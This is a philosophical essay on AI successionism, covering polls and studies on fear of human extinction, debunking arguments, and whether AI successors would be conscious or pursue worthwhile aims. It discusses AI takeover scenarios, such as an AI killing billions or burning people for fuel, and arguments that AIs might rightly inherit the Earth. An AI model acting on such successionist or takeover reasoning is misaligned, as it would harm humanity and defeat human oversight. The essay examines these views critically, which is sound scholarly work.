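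A fairer test would alter the infertility case. Suppose no more human children will be born, but a million androids like Data will carry on our science, our music and our jokes. Many people would be far less desolate than if nothing followed us, and to that extent Danaher is right. Suppose a doctor then discovers a cure for infertility, which would cost little and do the androids no harm. If the androids had supplied everything we wanted from an afterlife, our only reason to use the cure would be a wish for children of our own. Yet most people would surely be overjoyed, including those too old to have children. Danaher could accept this, because he doesn't want to stop people having biological children and thinks it may be best to have both kinds of offspring.

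### How much partiality can justify

The critic who told the parable of the forest recommends "a certain territoriality". In the critic's view, you are allowed to protect yourself and to have goals just because you have them, even if somebody has proved that something else would be "more optimal". This attitude is at least partly healthy, since a woman doesn't have to justify wanting grandchildren.

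But everyone can claim the same permission. The commenter who defended the superforest pointed out that the employees of an AI company could use it to ignore the critic and keep building, and the AIs could then use it to take everything. If the critic answers that nobody may take over other people's lives, he relies on a principle about rights rather than on territoriality. Another commenter asked what we should do if keeping humans in charge caused AIs to suffer enormously. Loyalty to one's own kind can't excuse that, any more than a father's love for his daughter would entitle him to keep servants in chains to make her life easier.

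Partiality towards humanity may also be permissible without being required. One commenter felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and didn't see either as "us". It's hard to show that he is mistaken. Those of us who love humanity have a reason to keep it going that he may lack, just as people who love a language have a reason to teach it to their children. But his indifference doesn't give him the right to end humanity, because it isn't his to end.

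It is also unclear whether partiality would justify preventing better lives. A couple may spend their savings on their own child, even if the money could have helped strangers conceive a happier one, but they may not sabotage a fertility clinic to keep happier children out of the neighbourhood. A ban on creating conscious AIs solely to keep human beings dominant would be uncomfortably like the sabotage, even though it would only prevent new lives and not hurt anyone already alive. The comparison would not apply to a ban meant to protect people from danger.

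In *coexistence*, partiality can justify keeping a fair share of the Earth for human beings and a real say in how they live. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that someone who builds AI at a big laboratory told her, with resignation, that he could see no future for humanity except under a hopefully benevolent superintelligence. She objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Williams's managerial aliens raise the same worry, and people may reasonably refuse to be managed even by kind and competent managers. But that doesn't entitle people to rule over AIs who would be their equals.

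*Peaceful replacement* puts the most weight on partiality, because nobody's rights are at stake. Wanting there to be people is a good reason to go on having children and to decline a polite request to stop. That reason can outweigh the benefit of having successors whose lives are somewhat better than ours. It is much less certain that it could outweigh an enormous gain, and Cohen doesn't claim that it could. But we don't have to choose between humans and AIs as long as both can live well.

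In *forced replacement*, we hardly need partiality toward humanity. The victims' right to their lives would be reason enough to resist, as it would for any group under attack, and it is a stronger argument than loyalty to the species. In *extinction without worthy successors*, nearly every view on which being extinct is a loss already implies that something terrible has happened. Partiality adds grief for the particular things we loved. It also gives people who see no impartial loss in a voluntary and painless end a reason to regret it, since they too may have hoped that someone would still be singing the songs they knew.

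## How far can the fear itself be trusted?

People who hope that someone will still be singing our songs in a thousand years often take the strength of that hope as a sign that something important is at stake. Sometimes a feeling does show that. A mountain guide who feels uneasy about a snow slope has good reason to turn back, even if she can't say why, because she has crossed hundreds of slopes and seen which ones slid. But a man who panics at every spider can't tell from his panic whether the one in the bath is venomous.

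An experienced guide's fear of a slope is evidence of danger because she probably wouldn't feel it if the slope were safe. Nobody has comparable experience with human extinction, so experience has never corrected anyone's dread of it. Psychologists can still test whether people's reactions change when the facts that ought to matter change.

### What people count as the loss

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. One group considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. (Parfit used 99% instead of 80%, but the researchers wanted recovery to seem plausible.) In this group, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and total death worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference between no catastrophe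 and 80% was greater than the difference between 80% and 100%, or the reverse. Only 23% chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

Other groups saw altered versions:

- *Zebras*: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, and no humans.
- *Sterility*: it kills nobody, but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- *Reminder*: it kills people as before, but the text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences and points out that survivors could recover.
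- *Utopia*: if anyone survives, humanity goes on to a very long future with no war, crime or depression. If nobody does, all human knowledge and culture is lost.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking judged the last step, from 80% to 100%, to be the greater one.

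| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| **Zebras** | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| **Sterility** | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| **Reminder** | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| **Utopia** | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the British and American participants, every increase over the original version was statistically significant except the American increase for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the future that would be lost.

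These results count against the idea that an instinct to preserve our own kind drives the judgement that extinction is uniquely bad. Such an instinct should make people mind the end of humanity more than the end of zebras, yet participants were more likely to judge losing the last 20% worse than losing the first 80% when the victims were zebras. They seem to have thought of zebras as a species and of humans as individuals. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In a separate American sample of 183, the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. So the judgement does respond to how good people expect the future to be, which ought to matter if being extinct is a loss.

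The fear may also depend on how the future is described. The utopia version describes a wonderful future and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it changes two things at once. People who care about happiness wherever it occurs and people who care about human culture would both be more likely to choose the last step. A further version could separate these motives by having everyone die and conscious AIs go on to enjoy the same utopia. If the British figure then fell from 77% back towards 23%, participants would have cared mainly about a good future, whoever had it. If it stayed near 77%, they would have wanted the future to be ours. None of the versions Schubert and colleagues tested included a successor to humanity.

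A follow-up by Caviola and different colleagues found that most people dislike the prospect of human extinction for more than one reason. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said bad and between 6% and 9% said good. American participants most strongly endorsed three reasons: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. On average, they thought even a painless extinction would be bad. The first two reasons concern more than the dying, though a civilisation of AI scholars might preserve the progress.

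### What the polls measure

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very, 35% somewhat). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but the question asks about systems that "could potentially" threaten us, so even someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand might well be somewhat concerned.

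Roser himself warns that the wording of a survey question affects the answers. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between excitement and concern about AI, 37% chose it. Even so, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

Fewer people expect extinction than worry about it. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The drop may reflect differences in the questions and samples more than changes in opinion. In the 2023 survey, 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control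 powerful AI, so at least 5% must have agreed with both statements. Their answers are consistent if they were worried about what people would do with AI they could control.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Much of the public's fear is therefore precautionary, and a good part of it is about what other people might do with AI. It would be wrong to call this fear selfish, as Shiller calls the fear of dangerous machines.

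The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a different question, whether people would want AI to succeed on its makers' terms. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes its survey of just over 2,000 Americans, which asked about the futures that AI laboratories hold up as success:

- 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI.
- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
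- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 72% opposed legal rights for AI.
- 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

Since these were meant to be good futures, the answers suggest that many people would object to AI taking the lead even if nobody died. But humans still exist in a world that AI runs, so the survey measures opposition to one form of coexistence. Measuring opposition to replacement would take other questions. A person could reject an AI-run world because she hates being managed, yet not object to AI minds inheriting the Earth after humanity ended peacefully. Another person might be happy to let machines govern as long as people kept having children.

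### Explaining the fear away

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Such an argument is easy to make about the fear of death. Ancestors who didn't mind dying left fewer children, so we would have evolved to dread death even if Epicurus was right that it does us no harm.

This argument is harder to extend to extinction. Natural selection favors animals that keep themselves and their young alive, but there has been almost no opportunity for it to favor worrying about the end of the species. That fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that, without prompting, most participants gave the end of the species little weight beyond the deaths. The argument also threatens feelings that successionists rely on. Evolution explains why we enjoy pleasure and pity creatures in pain, and if that made those feelings worthless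 as evidence, Shiller would have much less reason to say that his artificial creatures would have better lives than ours.

Status quo bias is a more serious charge. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it, called the reversal test, and their main example was human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people cleverer and also bad to make them less clever, she must think that people are already about as clever as they should be. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she owes an explanation. If she has none, we have reason to suspect that she simply prefers things as they are.

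To apply the test to succession, imagine that AIs with good lives have had the Earth to themselves for a thousand years. They find a vault of frozen human embryos and consider two proposals. One is to make room for some humans. The other is to stop creating new AIs and dwindle away, so that humans, who for some reason would be slightly happier, can have the whole planet. Most people would surely like the first proposal and think the second was mad. If so, they oppose replacing either humans or AIs with the other, which is the pattern that should make us suspicious.

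It does at least clear them of mere favouritism towards humans. They can also offer explanations, because Bostrom and Ord allow that a change may be bad because of the harm done in making it or the risks it brings. Dwindling away would spoil many plans and friendships, whether humans or AIs did it. Cohen's reluctance to lose valuable things that already exist would apply to the AIs with the vault as well as to us. A successionist may reply that Cohen has only turned status quo bias into a principle. The test can't settle that dispute, but it does show that defenders of humanity most need an argument against a peaceful replacement that everyone welcomed, since the transition might then do very little harm.

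In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, a blog post that draws on a dozen hour-long recorded conversations about AI risk, Robin Hanson argues that evolution made us generally wary of contemporaries who differ from us. It didn't give us a similar tendency to favour our distant descendants, because our ancestors could seldom do anything for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren. When we hear that AIs may soon become strange and powerful, he thinks this wariness dominates our reaction. But Hanson considers AIs our descendants, and in his Quillette essay on mind children he calls fighting them for their strangeness "a huge evolutionary mistake". In an earlier Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance" of what future AIs will be like.

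This is probably partly right. People fear strangers more than they should, and a machine with no face is about as unfamiliar as a stranger can be. But as an account of public opinion, it doesn't fit the polls well. More Americans are worried about what other people will do with AI than about autonomous agents. The 2023 survey also found that people tended to support basic protections for sentient AIs, and that researchers and forecasters had underestimated this concern. Hanson has said that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't overly strong terms for the attitude he has in mind. The 72% who oppose legal rights for AI may give him some support, but people can oppose those rights without hating AI.

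He also appeals to evolution in two incompatible ways. He argues that our wariness is suspect because natural selection produced it for reasons that no longer apply, and then that we ought to favour our descendants because selection would favour doing so. If the first argument is right, we shouldn't care what selection favours.

Hanson's best point is that if we aren't terrified of our descendants, we need a reason to be terrified of AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. One of their core arguments, in his paraphrase, is that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. That seems to apply to humans too. Our great-great-grandchildren will live in circumstances as foreign to us as ours would be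 to a medieval peasant, and human values have already changed enormously, often through competition and accident rather than careful thought.

One answer to Hanson's comparison is that perhaps it should make us worry more about our human descendants instead of less about AI. If human values drifted until our descendants cared for nothing but accountancy, that would be a loss, even if it happened slowly. The other answer is that even quite alien grandchildren probably won't kill their grandparents. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson notes that anyone who thinks AIs will be far less aligned with us than human descendants must think human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts changing much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that.

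People who fear that AI will wipe us out may be wrong, but they are making a prediction, and a theory about the instinct behind their fear can't refute it. Even an anxious person can notice a real danger, and should report it. A reader made much the same objection on Hanson's blog, saying that he and his friends very much welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could eliminate us as humans have eliminated less intelligent species. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that worry about AI is worry about an uncontrolled other, but asks whether that is always the bad sort of "othering".

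### Explaining the calm away

We can also ask why some people aren't afraid. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains successionism as a way to relieve the discomfort of building something dangerous. Kulveit lists five sources of this discomfort. People who build AI usually know the basic argument that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to be the heroes of their own stories. They may grieve in advance for a world in which human achievement no longer matters. A future without any value is painful to think about. People don't like to be on the losing side of history. And two or three centuries of experience have taught us that technical progress is usually good. Kulveit predicts that the discomfort will be worst for those closest to advanced AI, both in time and socially.

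Successionism is one way to relieve the fear, and Kulveit thinks it is among the less common. A worried engineer can also tell himself that the risk is low, that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, or that he has to be near the work to make it safe. The first is a forecast that evidence could show to be false. Successionism offers more complete relief, because on this view even the outcome he most feared would be a triumph.

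This explanation is plausible, and the "worthy successor" symposium, which employees of AI companies attended, is roughly what we would expect if it were true. But it can't fully explain the attitude, because Moravec was already welcoming the children of our minds in 1988, when hardly anyone worried about superintelligence. One commenter also pointed out that someone could write a very similar post about people who warn of AI danger, since they too get to be heroes and belong to a small group that has seen what everyone else has missed. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about beliefs in doom and some notes for a post about them.

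Most people who feel calm about extinction aren't building AI and don't need a heroic story. In the poll that The Argument reported, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but didn't put it in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

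The fear may be hard to trust partly because feelings don't grow with the stakes, which psychologists call scope neglect. In a study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000.

Günther Anders, writing in the age of the hydrogen bomb, had already made a similar idea central to his philosophy. He thought people could now make things whose effects they could not fully imagine or feel, the opposite of utopians, who imagine more than they can produce. In his view, we can mourn one person and perhaps picture ten dead, but our feelings fail when a bomb can kill a hundred thousand. He therefore thought people were too little afraid, and he urged them to stretch their imaginations until their fear matched the danger.

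In a somewhat similar study, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median for humanity was 9.5%. Many people seem not to take in how much larger humanity is than a city until they compare the two. But the comparison made no significant difference when the researchers asked participants to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as health care and education.

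In another of their experiments, a 10-to-15-minute lesson taught participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. In an earlier survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. But when a different sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

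Anders probably wouldn't have been surprised, but scope neglect isn't the only explanation. Someone who puts the sick and the poor first may believe that we owe more to people who are suffering now, which is a moral view rather than a failure of imagination. They may also think that governments know how to build hospitals but have little idea how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine either possibility closely.

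Defenders of humanity who use Anders's point must also apply it to AIs. If we can't feel the deaths of eight billion people, we can't feel the happiness of trillions of AIs either, and a successionist can say this is why that happiness doesn't move us. Our feelings are a poor measure of both *L* and *S*, the well-being that humans and their successors would have. They are a better guide to which particular things we love, because we know those things at a scale we can feel.

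### With the motives set aside

Even if we set aside arguments that rest on anyone's fear or need for consolation, successionists can still say that well-being matters whoever has it, and that there might be minds with far more of it than ours. But as Kulveit's appendix points out, it is easy to defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and much harder to show that the forms likely to happen if we don't prevent them would be good. Successionists sometimes argue for the first claim and then act as if they had established the second.

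Opponents of creating AI successors can still say that killing people wrongs them and that systems we can't control might do it. They can also say that being extinct would be a loss, but how great a loss depends on what would follow and on which theory of value is right, not on how bad it feels to imagine. Love of particular human things gives the people who feel it reasons of their own, however evolution produced it, but it isn't evidence of how great the loss would be.

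Disagreements about AI danger depend less on values than a focus on motives would suggest. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They found that optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether we could recover from its failures.

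That doesn't show that everyone agrees about successors. Guests on one podcast don't represent AI researchers as a whole, and Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated. A guest who assumes that extinction is unacceptable may never have considered whether he would still think so if a wonderful successor replaced us. But LeCun and Yampolskiy can continue their argument without settling that question, and neither could win it by showing that the other was afraid or wasn't afraid enough.

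## Would AI successors have lives or aims of value?

People can argue about whether AI will kill us without asking what it would do with the Earth afterwards. Anyone who thinks that good successors could make up for our extinction does have to ask, because everything then depends on what the successors are like. Shiller could assume that designers will get the minds they want. Without that assumption, three conditions need checking:

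- The successors are conscious.
- Their lives go well.
- They pursue things worth pursuing.

An AI successor could be conscious, have a good life or pursue worthwhile aims without doing all three. It might search for cures but feel nothing, be conscious but miserable, or be happy but spend forever making crystals.

Theories of value disagree about which conditions matter. Hedonists think that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if you get what you want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for you whether or not you want them. Any of these theories can be used to define "well-being" in the total view. Some philosophers think that value lies in rational or moral activity instead.

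| Where the value lies | Must successors be conscious? | Must their lives go well? | Must their aims be worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total view, hedonism** | Yes | Yes, with more pleasure than pain | Only if their aims affect how anyone feels |
| **Total view, desire theory** | Disputed | Yes, by getting what they want | No |
| **Total view, objective list** | On most versions | Yes | Largely, since friendship and knowledge are part of living well |
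| **Rational or moral activity** | Disputed | No | Yes |

A desire theorist has to say that the crystal-maker is thriving as long as it gets its crystals. On a person-affecting view, even successors who met all three conditions wouldn't make up for anything done to us.

### Successors who feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think human extinction would be a great loss and want us to prevent it, but they propose artificial successors in case we can't. Climate change or an incurable virus might one day make extinction unavoidable, and if it came slowly enough, we could use the time to build humanoid robots that learn to imitate us. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her sick daughter. The proposed robots would copy people's voices, knowledge, tastes and affections, and an algorithm would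 help choose which traits and people to pass on.

These robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are. Lavazza and Vilaça regard sentient beings as the main source of value in the universe, so they admit that much would be lost. But they think the robots would have an "intermediate" value, greater than a tool's. The robots might behave morally without having moral feelings, as Klara does when she gives up a part she needs in the hope of saving the girl. They might also restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards creatures like us.

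Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world of unconscious machines would contain much of value. Some philosophers think that knowledge, virtue and friendship can be good apart from any experience of them. If they are right, and if a person survives wherever their psychology does and an unconscious machine can have the right psychology, then we could survive human extinction as machines that feel nothing. Erler asks whether anyone would want to. Few people would accept extra years as a sort of sleepwalker, even if they might become a superb pianist or finish their novel, when neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously hear the music or read the book.

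That case concerns what we would want for ourselves, so Erler adds one that doesn't. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go far better than any human. Erler's case is a world of similar programs that achieve more and more in science, ethics and the arts, with no conscious observer. Someone could insist that a beautiful proof is worth having even if nobody appreciates it, but it is harder to say this about the robots' good behaviour. Klara's sacrifice matters because there is a girl who might die, whereas kindness on a planet of unfeeling robots wouldn't make anything better for anyone.

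Lavazza and Vilaça answered that we can work to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They agreed that an unfeeling AI wouldn't preserve the value human beings have, and based their case on what successors might bring about, including new forms of conscious life. They also suggested hybrids that combine electronics with lab-grown human brain tissue, in the hope of getting closer to beings with value of their own. This is a reasonable defence of building the robots, but it abandons most of the claim that a world of robots would be good. The robots would be like a seed vault, which is worth having because its seeds may grow, but which preserves nothing anyone wanted if they never do.

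AI successors would also be poor insurance against extinction caused by AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça thought a network of artificial successors might be able to resist a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that a network strong enough to do that should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing us. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the rogue AI might itself be a "super-successor", since humans had made and educated it. In the standard scenarios, though, it would be an unconscious tool pursuing some goal in a way nobody intended, for example by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Erler sees little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

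### How likely are conscious machines?

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 50% chance that one will be created by 2050. Most participants doubted that a computer could have well-being without experience. If they are right, AI successors would need subjective experience to have well-being.

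The 90% covers every kind of computer system, so we can't infer much from it about any particular AI. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to be capable of experience, yet they expected the first conscious systems to come from machine learning, as today's AI does. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

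AI companies disagree about the moral status of their current systems. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status and, as Caviola and Saad note, has started a research programme on their welfare. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he called the study of AI welfare premature and dangerous, partly because it could feed people's delusions and make them more dependent on AI. This concern would apply even if the models were conscious, so it isn't evidence that they aren't.

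Neither company gives the successionist much support. Uncertainty about whether a system has moral status may be a good reason not to torment it, because we lose little by holding back if it turns out to feel nothing. We would lose far more by making that mistake after giving it the Earth in our place, so replacing us can require much stronger evidence of moral status than restraint does.

### Conscious and miserable

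A conscious being can have a bad life as well as a good one. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking it would. The optimists expected that people would design some of these minds for well-being and that the minds would be able to modify themselves. The pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

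Animals probably evolved pain because it helps keep them from damaging themselves. A superintelligence that needed billions of workers might give them pain for the same reason, if it didn't care how they felt. The successors' well-being, *S* in the formula *G* + *L* − *S*, would then be negative, and replacement would be worse than an Earth with nobody on it. The scale could quickly become enormous. The median participant thought that digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of the first one's creation.

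Even if we agreed that the successors' lives were worth living, and on how good each one was, we might disagree about whether creating them made the world better. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold, called the critical level. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that the best possible world on the total view could be bad on a critical-level theory. In the earlier example, 100 billion crowded AIs each have a well-being of 10. On the total view, their lives add 1,000 billion points. If the critical level is 20, each life counts as minus 10, so the same lives subtract 1,000 billion.

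### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future whose shapers have not inherited human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks that value is fragile because it has many parts, and because a powerful mind that lacks just one of them may sacrifice it completely for the sake of the others. He gives examples of minds that have nearly all of our values:

- A mind that doesn't get bored finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
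- A mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend gives itself the feelings without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them.

Only the last of these minds lacks consciousness. The others might be blissfully happy, and if so, a hedonist should welcome them. Most people don't, which suggests that they care about more than how successors feel. So anyone who uses these examples to show that value is fragile assumes that hedonism is false.

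Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, so the claim is less narrow-minded than it may sound. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would matter most, and says that if aliens had evolved just a few such values, we might want to befriend them.

Any intelligent agent has to divide its time between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. An efficient agent explores to some extent, but settles down once further search is no longer worthwhile. Human boredom makes us want something new even then, so a successor without it might end up repeating itself. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if many AIs had to compete in a changing world, any that stopped learning would lose, so something like curiosity would survive. That is a fair reply to the fear that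 all minds would end up repeating themselves. But competition would preserve only the curiosity that helps a mind to win, and it might not preserve joy or friendship.

Whether value is fragile depends partly on how goods combine. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a near-best future is a fragile target, and considers the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five factors, each at half its best possible level. The future is then worth about 3% of the best one if we multiply them, and 50% if we average them. Neither method seems right for every good. A society without humour would be sadder but still worth living in, whereas one without consciousness might have nothing of value. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is most convincing for goods like consciousness, and we don't know how many of those there are.

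### Why broad-minded values don't come free

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares (2023), Yudkowsky's co-author, writes that he would count it as a win if weird artificial minds filled the future with their own sort of fun, but he doesn't expect them to have any. He is replying to a charge he often hears, that people who worry about AI are prejudiced in favour of carbon-based life.

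He tells a story in which humans travelling through space meet the drones of an ant queen, who would like to kill them and take their resources. The humans ask whether sentient creatures don't naturally care about one another. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Our wish for aliens to flourish in their own way concerns others, but it is still ours, and a mind doesn't acquire it just by being intelligent. Another of his stories is for people who think a complex future must be valuable. In it, an AI burns everyone for fuel and builds galaxies full of puppet shows, no two alike, which nobody watches.

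*Niceness is unnatural* argues that there are many ways to gain the benefits our ancestors got from kindness without being kind. For instance, a creature that could keep perfect accounts of favours and debts might cooperate very well without caring about anyone. If kindness arose because our ancestors couldn't keep such accounts, a machine able to keep them might never develop it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thinks we should try hard to avoid one. But he noted that humans care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones, and he thought AIs might too. An AI that cared only slightly might leave us a trillionth of the universe's resources to use as we liked. Soares replied that a mind can ruin those it means to help, for example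 by granting a series of wishes, each welcome at the time, that lead to an outcome they would never have chosen. Christiano answered that anyone who really wanted to help would ask us first, and would notice that we didn't want to die.

Christiano seems right that avoiding murder doesn't take a very precise kind of caring, though this leaves open how likely AIs are to care at all. A trillionth of the reachable universe would include millions of stars, more than enough for coexistence. But a little kindness towards us wouldn't make the rest of the AI's future good, since the AI might leave us those stars and cover all the others with crystals.

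### Good successors that don't share our goals

Christiano has also asked when an AI would be a good successor even though it wasn't trying to do what we want. He once called this his best guess at the most important question in moral philosophy. A mind can have interests that count without being a good successor. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, which summarises his essay, compares AIs with animals, since we can think it wrong to hurt a cow without thinking that cows should decide the future of the galaxy.

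He imagines simulating the Earth on a computer and rerunning evolution until a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours appears. We could study how its people behave in many situations and hand over control only if they seemed decent. He finds the golden rule compelling here. One way to apply it is to ask whether the simulated people would give a civilisation like ours the same chance if they were in our position. They would have raised children and learned to live with neighbours, as our ancestors did, so we would have more reason to expect kindness from them than from a mind with no such history.

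Readers doubted that we could predict an alien society well enough to run this test, and one thought doing so might be as hard as aligning an AI. The experiment would also be monstrous if simulated animals can suffer, because it would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger and predation. Nobody is building AI this way. Christiano concluded that we should prefer an AI that does what we want, partly because we could still hand over control later.

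Barnett (2024) is less worried. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that total utilitarians should compare a future run by unaligned AIs with the future humans would actually create, not the best one they could create. Most people spend most of what they have on themselves and those close to them, and hardly anyone tries to maximize total happiness. AIs that learned from us might have a similar mix of motives, and if they were also conscious, their future wouldn't obviously contain less well-being than ours.

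This is the right comparison, and factory farming should make it an uncomfortable one for humans. But even a small difference in motives could make one future much better than the other. Suppose that 1% of humanity's resources go to people who are deliberately trying to do good, and that they produce 100 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. That 1% would account for about half of all the value. An AI future with no such altruists would be worth about half as much as ours, while one that devoted 2% of its resources to altruism would be worth about one and a half times as much.

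A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expected humans who thought hard about their values to become more altruistic, and didn't expect most of the beings that matter to be by-products of the economy. The critic admitted that none of these considerations makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable. A plainer difference between the two futures is that we know humans are conscious, whereas Barnett has to argue that his AIs would be.

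### Trusting humans, trusting machines

Joe Carlsmith applies the argument from fragility to human beings. If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would ruin the future by pursuing them to the limit, one of our neighbours might ruin it too, given that much power. Human beings don't all want the same things, and two people who reflected for a thousand years might end up further apart than when they began. Someone who distrusts AIs because their values won't exactly match ours seems to have the same reason to distrust other people, and perhaps even their own future self. But someone who thinks other people's values are close enough has admitted that a good future doesn't require a perfect match.

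In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that we should align AI with human preferences as they stand, for a related reason. Some humans are sadists, and aligning an AI with a sadist's preferences wouldn't make it good.

Reasons to distrust other humans are not reasons to trust AIs. Carlsmith suggests looking at how an agent treats those who want different things. By niceness, he means giving what others want some weight of its own, so that the fact that somebody doesn't want to die is a reason not to kill them. A being could have aims we found baffling and still be nice in this sense. But when we live with other people, we also rely on laws to restrain them and on the fact that no human has ever controlled everything. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore a reason to worry about any human or machine with that much power.

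### Would a clever enough mind find the truth?

Many successionists think this worry underestimates intelligence. A mind vastly wiser than ours, they say, would understand better than we do what is worth pursuing, so we should let it choose. That argument has several steps:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them.
3. Any mind that discovered them would want to act on them.
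4. So a sufficiently intelligent successor would pursue what is really good.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on every premise. Premise 1 is moral realism. If it is false, and what is good depends on what some group of beings cares about, then intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Like the crystal-maker, an AI could understand human values perfectly and share none of them. Its aims would depend on the values it started with and how it changed them.

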